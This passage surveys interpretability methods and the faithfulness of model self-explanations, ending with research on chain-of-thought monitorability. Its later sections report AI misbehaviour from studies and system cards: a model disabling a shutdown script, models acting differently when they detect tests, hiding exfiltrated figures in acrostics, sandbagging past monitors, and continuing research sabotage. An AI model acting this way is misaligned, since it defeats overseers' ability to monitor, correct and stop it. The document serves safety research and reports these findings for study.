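As with attribution, removing a part requires choosing a value to replace its activity. Zero is the simplest choice, but if the part's activity is never near zero on ordinary text, later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly use the part's average activity over a set of texts instead.

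Activation patching takes the stand-in from a second prompt. Suppose an engineer gives the legal tool two prompts that are identical except that a retrieved passage states the undue burden standard in one and rational basis review in the other. After "The court will apply the", the model gives "undue" a probability of 0.90 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. The engineer then runs the second prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output that the same head produced on the first. If the probability of "undue" rises to 0.60, the head has restored this share of the difference:

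$$\frac{0.60-0.05}{0.90-0.05}\approx 0.65$$

The experiment shows that changing this head changes the answer, which attention weights alone can't establish. But it measures only what differs between the two prompts. A head that does the same thing on both, such as detecting that the name of a legal standard comes next, would score zero even if the model could not answer without it.

Ablating one of two heads changes nothing if either is enough to produce the answer, just as with removing passages one at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which two parts push the output in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged because their effects cancel, so someone who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither part was doing anything.

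Component attribution, which Shah, Ilyas and Madry proposed in 2024, does for internal parts what ContextCite does for the sentences of a prompt. The analyst ablates many random sets of parts and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$f(S)\approx b+\sum_{c\notin S}w_c$$

Here $S$ is the set of ablated parts, $f(S)$ is the output without them, and $w_c$ is the estimated contribution of part $c$.

The weights of the two interchangeable heads depend on how much of the network the analyst switches off. If each part has a 10 percent chance of being ablated, losing the first head matters only in the 10 percent of runs that also lack the second, so each head gets a weight of 0.1. If the chance is 50 percent, each gets 0.5. Both weights are better than the zero that single ablations would give, but a sum of separate weights can't express that the model needs one of the two heads and either will work.

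A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so analysts often estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. Arora and colleagues first tried a version of integrated gradients that moves a neuron's activity from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They got better results with RelP, a method that builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. For a given input, RelP treats the network's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers, so it can score every neuron in one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

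### Learning a dictionary of features

For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

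A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Its input is the activity $x$ at one place in the language model, recorded over a large amount of text. It describes each $x$ using a small selection from a long list of features:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The numbers in $f$ are the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. In the classic version, training minimizes

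$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity. Suppose using one more feature, at a strength of 3, would cut the squared error from 4 to 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the feature adds 1.5 to the penalty and cuts the error term by 3, so training favors using it. With $\lambda=2$, it adds 6 to the penalty, so training favors leaving the error in place. By choosing $\lambda$, the analyst also sets how much of the model's activity goes undescribed.

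The output is a dictionary of features, with the passages that activate each one most strongly. A person or another language model reads those passages and proposes a name, such as "standards of judicial review". The name is a hypothesis about the feature, and training does not test it.

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to a layer's neurons and learns to predict what those neurons will add to the model's state. The first term of the loss becomes $\|m(x)-\hat{m}\|^2$, where $m(x)$ is the layer's real contribution. The transcoder can therefore replace the layer, and an analyst can follow the effect of one feature on another through the model. A cross-layer transcoder has features that contribute to several layers at once.

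Arora and colleagues list several faults of learned features. The features only approximate the model, and the remaining error has no interpretation. A feature can also *split*, so that a single concept in one dictionary of features becomes several narrower ones in another. Each dictionary needs extra training, so following a model as it develops takes a lot of compute.

### Dividing the weights

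SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activity using a second network of a different design. Bushnaq and colleagues instead divide up the network's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W\approx\sum_c \vec{U}_c\vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each part $c$ detects one pattern, $\vec{V}_c$, in the incoming activity and writes another, $\vec{U}_c$, in proportion to how strongly it detected the first. An extra part holds any remainder, so the parts sum exactly to the original weights.

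For every token, a helper network estimates how important each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, it should be possible to remove the part wholly or partly without changing the model's output. If it is 1, the part has to stay. Training penalizes five things:

- changes in the output when random amounts of the unimportant parts are missing
- changes in the output when an adversary picks the most damaging combination of removals
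- high importance scores, so that few parts count as necessary for any one token
- parts that are important on many tokens, which encourages each to do one job
- a large remainder

The adversary rules out a decomposition that has a separate part for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output on its own text and ignored on all others. Such a decomposition would reproduce the training data perfectly but explain nothing about how the model works. It fails because the supposedly unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, so they must be harmless when some of them stay in. The parts built for other texts would ruin the output.

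Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The result had about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for any one token. Unlike transcoders, the method covers attention as well as neurons, and it found parts that span several attention heads.

### From "princess" to "her"

An attribution graph shows how the parts influence one another on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues score the influence of an earlier part $c'$ on a later part $c$ as

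$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the later part is to the earlier one. The asterisk means the calculation blocks every route through other parts. The other factors are the earlier part's activity and its importance. The analyst then prunes the graph, keeping only the parts the model needs for one chosen token.

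In one example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". It has to predict that a pronoun is coming and use "princess" to choose the right one. The graph has two main routes.

One path carries the information that the subject is female, starting from the embedding of "princess". In the first layer, one part responds to the word and passes its signal to another that is active on women's names and text about women. In the last layer, an attention part picks up this signal at the position of "princess", and another delivers it to the position of "lost", where it raises the score of "her". The attention moves this information simply because "princess" is the previous word, and the model moves information from the previous word on almost every token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the part that delivers the signal, the model's top prediction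 changed to "his".

In the other route, parts in the first layer respond to the verb "lost", and two parts in the third layer then raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

This is a satisfying account, and just six parts are enough to carry it out. But the researchers also produced a version of the graph with 150 parts by requiring it to survive adversarial removals. They tested both graphs by removing the parts outside them in three ways:

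| Graph | Remove unneeded parts as scored | Remove random amounts | Remove the most damaging combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The numbers are the probability of "her". The six parts can produce the word, but they can't suppress the other processes in the network that favor different words. They also give "her" a probability of 90 percent, compared with 59 percent in the intact model, which is a warning sign because a faithful account should match the model's own probability. In the hardest test, even the larger graph gave a probability below the model's 0.586, so it is still missing something, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150 parts.

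An example with brackets shows how misleading the easier tests can be. The model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention parts in the second layer of the real model cut this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the graph left the probability near 1 under the easiest test, but cut it to 0.021 under adversarial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much of the published work on circuits relies on tests without an adversary, and so probably leaves out many parts.

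### The dispute over neurons

Earlier evidence suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron in the small model of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Several 2026 studies reached very different conclusions, though they address different questions.

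Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured whether it preferred "have" or "has". They ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average activity, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They score a circuit $C$ by

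$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should be 0. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, roughly matching SAE features.

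Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and switching to RelP closed the rest of the gap. Arora and colleagues also examined questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

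These results show that a few neurons can control a behavior, but not that a person can understand most neurons. The test sentences also follow simple templates, although the main result held when the ranking used single sentences instead of matched pairs. The adversarial experiments suggest that more neurons may take part than the 200 that are enough, because replacing everything outside a circuit with averages is a less demanding test than searching for the most damaging combination. The second measure would expose a large backup outside the circuit, but it also tests only one combination.

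In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata studied what individual neurons do, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons branch out from one meaning to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the mixture was arbitrary. Cammarata also withdraws a famous piece of evidence for superposition that he helped find in 2019, when an image network seemed to store a car among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination.

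The 90 percent figure depends on judgment, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It counts as responding to one subject only if the analyst ignores the weak responses or groups all these topics together. This makes the figure hard to compare with those from 2023, which also came from different models and used different scoring.

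Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2 percent of the expert neurons with the weakest activity. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent.

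Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents study individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy test because random text seldom touches on a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activity, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

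The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the 92.2 percent figure comes from one model and leaves out a group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group included, the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 8. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

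Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. This number is consistent with the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues, because preserving all of a model's predictions on ordinary text takes far more than preserving its choice between "have" and "has". A person with a narrow question may be able to work with neurons, but understanding the whole model becomes a larger task as the model grows.

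Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's state rather than what activates it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. These subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

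This low figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the state, multiplied by its activity, so its output can vary much less than its inputs. "John" could arguably be counted as one concept or two, since it names different people in the two cases. The figure also depends on the *J-lens*, the tool that translated each pattern into words by estimating how activity in a middle layer affects the words the model is likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J-lens averages over many positions in the training text, some of them very noisy, and that a version discarding much of the noise works better.

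Shone and Dunlap found that facts remain spread across neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact. In a legal tool, this would mean that no single neuron stores the fact that *Casey* was overruled, even if every neuron involved is readable.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models whose designs are secret. The same reply recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate behavior that nobody has seen yet. A description of a neuron comes from text that someone has already run through the model, so it is least reliable in exactly those cases.

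The evidence now favors treating neurons as usable parts. They are already in the model and leave no reconstruction error, and they did about as well as learned features on the one benchmark where researchers carefully compared the two. But all of these studies are about neurons, and in the "princess" example, attention connected the subject to the pronoun.

### What a circuit leaves unexplained

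Replacing a model with a description of it usually makes performance worse. One way to measure the loss is to find when, during training, the original model performed as well as the replacement. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept all of their parts and dropped only the remainder, the replacement matched the original after 82 percent of its training. When they kept only the parts that mattered for each token, the figure fell to 8 to 12 percent. For comparison, they cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and reached 10 percent.

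Early training teaches a model a great deal, so even 10 percent corresponds to a model that writes recognizable English. It lacks what the model learned later, much of which is probably rare or difficult knowledge. A description that reproduces most ordinary text could therefore miss the computation behind an unusual point of law.

Robustness is limited too. An adversary that took 20 steps to find harmful removals did moderate damage to the decomposed model, but one that took 160 steps destroyed its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that play no role. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

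Most circuits also explain only one prompt. When the researchers changed "princess" to "prince", 95 of the 150 parts stayed the same, but the route that carried the subject's sex disappeared. The parts that replaced it were less specific, responding in both male and female contexts, which suggests that the model predicts "his" by default. An analyst who had studied only the first prompt might have expected a matching "male" route. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of whole behaviors, but have not yet done so.

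Different explanations can fit the same behavior equally well. Neurons and SAE features both produce small, accurate circuits for verb agreement, and the 6-part and 150-part graphs both predict "her", so we can't choose between them by checking whether they reproduce the output. Stricter tests can rule out some explanations, as the adversary did, but more than one may remain.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can compute the model's output from an attribution graph without the original model. The graph shows how strongly one part influenced another, but not the rule that connects them. The arrows could look the same whether two parts add their effects or one acts only when the other is present. Such a circuit would therefore fail the coverage test of Merry and colleagues, which requires a claim about every combination of parts. The arrows can also be inaccurate because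 they rely on gradients, which make an important connection look weak when an attention head has put nearly all of its weight on one position.

The amount of work is another obstacle to explaining a legal answer. The "princess" graph explains one token from a model with 67 million parameters. A 300-token answer would need up to 300 graphs, and the model that produced it may be thousands of times larger.

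### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team had switched to narrower problems with measurable results. They wrote that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach and that progress toward it had been disappointing.

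Their experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed a model's activity using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell what a better score made possible. Results on practical tasks were mixed. The team had predicted that detectors built from SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether the model has learned facts about a person or thing.

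Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that much simpler tools work better when they do. One such tool is a linear probe, the kind of detector that Schwalbe and Schels trained to find digits on traffic signs. An engineer who wants to know whether the legal tool's model represents that a case has been overruled should probably train a probe on labeled cases rather than search an SAE's features.

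The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called *steering*, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This is not a precise estimate of how the model would behave in use, because steering only partly removed the awareness of being tested and also alters the model. But the increase showed that the original zero was misleading, and the researchers discovered this without fully explaining any circuit.

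In another example, DeepMind's team did not examine any internal parts when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its assigned math problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

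Some readers objected to the change of direction. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can tell in advance what practical value a major scientific discovery will have, and that demanding quick results would steer researchers away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that measuring success on practical tasks is appealing but calls the approach "quietly broken". Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue basic questions, and they don't rule out that full reverse engineering could work with more time. They are arguing about where most additional effort should go.

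Anthropic announced a similar shift a year later. Its interpretability team's main goal used to be a full understanding of how networks work, but the team now favors research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring their internal activity matters more. Another is that Claude and other systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

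Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They train one language model to describe a list of activity values in words and another to recover the values from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

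Neurons have also proved modestly useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviors deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making models unlearn hazardous knowledge about computer security, and most appeared only to hide the knowledge.

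## Explanations that a language model writes about itself

A lawyer who uses a research tool is much more likely to read an explanation that the model writes about itself than an attribution score or a circuit. The lawyer can get one in plain English with a one-sentence request, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer without being asked. Examining a model's internal parts requires access to the model and a lot of specialist work.

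### Before the answer or after it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The legal tool might first write that the question concerns an abortion restriction, then that *Reynolds* describes the undue burden standard, and then that this standard applies. A requested rationale comes afterwards, when the lawyer asks the tool why it gave that answer. The two texts could match word for word, but they relate to the answer differently. If $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the chain of thought, $y$ the answer and $e$ the requested rationale, the model writes them in these orders:

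$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\quad y\sim p(y\mid x,c)$$

$$y\sim p(y\mid x),\quad e\sim p(e\mid x,y)$$

A chain of thought written before the answer can influence it, because the text is part of the model's input by the time it answers, whereas a rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it.

A chain of thought can still fail to describe how the model reached its answer. The answer depends on both $x$ and $c$, so the model may get it from the prompt or from its training without using the written steps. Each written token also takes a lot of computation that the text doesn't show. In the "princess" example, a chain of internal parts carried the subject's sex to the pronoun, and the only sign of this in the text was the word "her".

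Training doesn't necessarily make a model's explanations of itself accurate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the score depends only on the answer, the model learns to write reasoning that helps it reach good answers, and describing its own computation accurately doesn't raise the score.

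Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a stronger case against rationales that a model gives on request. The model produces a rationale by predicting text, just as it produces an answer. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the internal activity behind the answer, and the rationale can't reflect these if the model has no access to them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but Sarkar argues that the explanation is no better grounded.

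When a language model explains an answer in the same conversation, it processes the earlier text again, and its attention heads can draw on the internal activity at those positions. Some information about how the answer arose is therefore available to the model, but it may still report that information inaccurately.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases. That reply came from the same process that had produced the invented cases and added no evidence that they existed.

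### Planting a hint

The most common test of a written explanation is to ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. To test the legal tool, an engineer could add a line saying that a senior partner expects the undue burden standard to apply.

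*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the best-known early test of such explanations. It used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning questions. Some prompts included worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A", and in others the user suggested an answer. These hints cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong choice.

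Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment with two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, along with the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These rates are far higher than one in 426, though the studies used different hints and questions. With more reinforcement learning, the rate rose at first, then leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set.

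An omitted hint shows only that an explanation is incomplete, which is less serious than being false. A model might notice the suggested answer, work through the problem properly and find the suggestion convincing. Its written steps would then describe real reasoning but leave out what prompted it. The test also detects only the influences that researchers planted, so a model that passed could still be relying on something else that it never mentions.

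Random variation complicates the scoring, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes change them without any hint. The Anthropic study corrected for this, and OpenAI doesn't report results for hint tests in which the hint had a detectable effect on fewer than 10 percent of questions.

### Editing the reasoning

A second test changes the chain of thought and lets the model answer from the altered version, to measure whether the model uses the written steps at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the steps, or replaced them with meaningless filler.

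The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three of the eight tasks, which were easier for the model. On those three, the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Filler didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which is evidence against the idea that the model was storing information in its exact choice of words.

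Both outcomes are hard to interpret for a single answer. If an engineer changes a step in the legal tool's reasoning to "rational basis review applies" and the tool still answers "undue burden", the answer may not depend on the written reasoning. The tool may also have detected the error in the altered step and corrected it, which would be a sign of careful reasoning. If the answer does change, the engineer knows that the step influenced it, but learns little about how the model came to write that step.

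This test has nothing to measure in a requested rationale. Deleting or rewriting the rationale leaves the earlier answer exactly as it was.

### Predicting the next answer

A third test is whether an explanation lets a reader predict how the model will answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that states that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to state that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation was misleading. In the paper's experiments, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations did not make the predictions more accurate.

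The test works on both kinds of explanation and measures whether a user can predict the model's other answers, which users need to do. If the legal tool attributes its answer to *Reynolds* and the undue burden standard, a lawyer can predict that it will apply the same standard to another state's abortion law. The lawyer can check this in a minute by asking the tool about that law, without access to the model's internals.

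A fair score for an explanation should count only how much it improves readers' predictions. If people correctly predict 80 of 100 new answers from the original question and answer alone, and 85 when they also have the explanation, the explanation should score 5 points, not 85.

The choice of new questions also matters. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, analyses an explanation that works nearly as well as the true pattern overall but is systematically wrong for one type of case. If a share $\lambda$ of new cases comes specifically from that type, and the rest come from the usual mix, the explanation's extra error is at least

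$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

where $\delta$ is its average extra error on the bad type and $\varepsilon_0$ is the small difference in error on the usual mix. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.01$, drawing a tenth of the cases from the bad type guarantees an extra error of 0.04. An explanation can therefore do well on typical legal questions and mislead a lawyer whose practice consists of unusual ones.

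Accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. The explanation "The tool follows the most recent case in its search results" might predict nearly every answer even if the model doesn't use dates and relies on the first passage, which happens to be the newest.

### Whether the text counts as an explanation

Sarkar concludes that language models don't explain themselves, and calls their self-descriptions "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. They read like justifications but have no special authority. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and other researchers extended the objection to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They argued that this text is at best a partial account, because a network spreads its computation over many parts that work at the same time, while a chain of thought is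 a single line of steps. They estimated that about a quarter of recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

Language models can't do some tasks without writing out the steps. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. To multiply two long numbers, a model may have to write down intermediate results and read them again, as a person does on paper. The text is then part of the computation. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes this from written reasoning that a model doesn't need. When the researchers made a harmful task hard enough to require written reasoning, the models' reasoning revealed what they were doing, and the models needed considerable help to hide it.

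Lanham's results fit this view, since editing mattered most on the algebra problems. So do some of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. In one, the prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, and still answered correctly. The question tested recall, so the model evidently didn't need to write anything to answer it. In another test, Astra had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters. It followed the instruction, but still wrote out all the equations.

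OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. This supports treating the chain of thought as informative on hard problems, but less so for the undue burden answer, because recalling which standard applies to abortion restrictions probably takes few written steps, if any. The tool could recall the wrong standard and then write a plausible argument for it.

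The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sarkar and Barez object to treating the text as a complete and reliable account of the mechanism, and Emmons doesn't claim it is one. A text can omit most of a computation and still reveal an intention to cheat on a test. Sarkar also mentions a study in which a model's own ratings of word importance performed about as well as LIME, so even explanations given on request can sometimes be useful evidence about the model.

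Sarkar sees another use for these explanations. People usually want to know whether an output is right and how to fix it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs an explanation of the formula and would gain little from an explanation of the model. Sarkar therefore suggests that a system asked to explain itself should first warn that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. A lawyer could check each argument against the sources without assuming that it had caused the answer.

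### Less informative reasoning in 2026

If written reasoning is informative mainly when a model needs it, then it should become less informative as models need it less. The newest measurements suggest that this is happening.

OpenAI tests this through *monitorability*, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out facts about the first model's behavior. Some of the tests plant a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

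$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

When the monitor was given only the written reasoning, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was often short or empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. Sol was also the monitor, and its own style of reasoning may be easier for it to interpret, though this wouldn't explain the cases where Astra's reasoning was empty.

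The length of the reasoning only partly explains whether it discloses what influenced an answer. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but even long reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin found the same failure in 2023. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did. Someone who read only Astra's reasoning would have missed an influence that the final answer sometimes disclosed.

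Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions and final answers, but some of this improvement is misleading. In one test, both models had secretly passed on confidential figures. Sol hid them in places like acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code. This made Astra easier to catch, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the difference to better intentions.

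Astra also has far more control over its reasoning. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write that reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to, it could also perform badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. These results show what the model can do when instructed, not what it does in ordinary use. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt.

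Anthropic reports a similar trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, which solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. The system card also describes inspections of the model's internal activity during safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures don't separate awareness that the model wrote down from awareness that it didn't, so they don't show how often a model concealed its suspicion.

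*claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this earlier Anthropic model recognised in about 29 percent of test sessions that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The figure comes from a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and these translations can be wrong.

A model's output can also differ from its written reasoning. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a set of forum notes on the same document, describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely to differ from its reasoning. In such cases the reasoning may be more honest than the output, which may be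 all the user sees.

### Why the trend may continue

The cause seems to be closely tied to what makes models better. Developers measure a model's basic skill at predicting text by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the tokens of a text the model predicts. If it gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and at one in four it is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect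 stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

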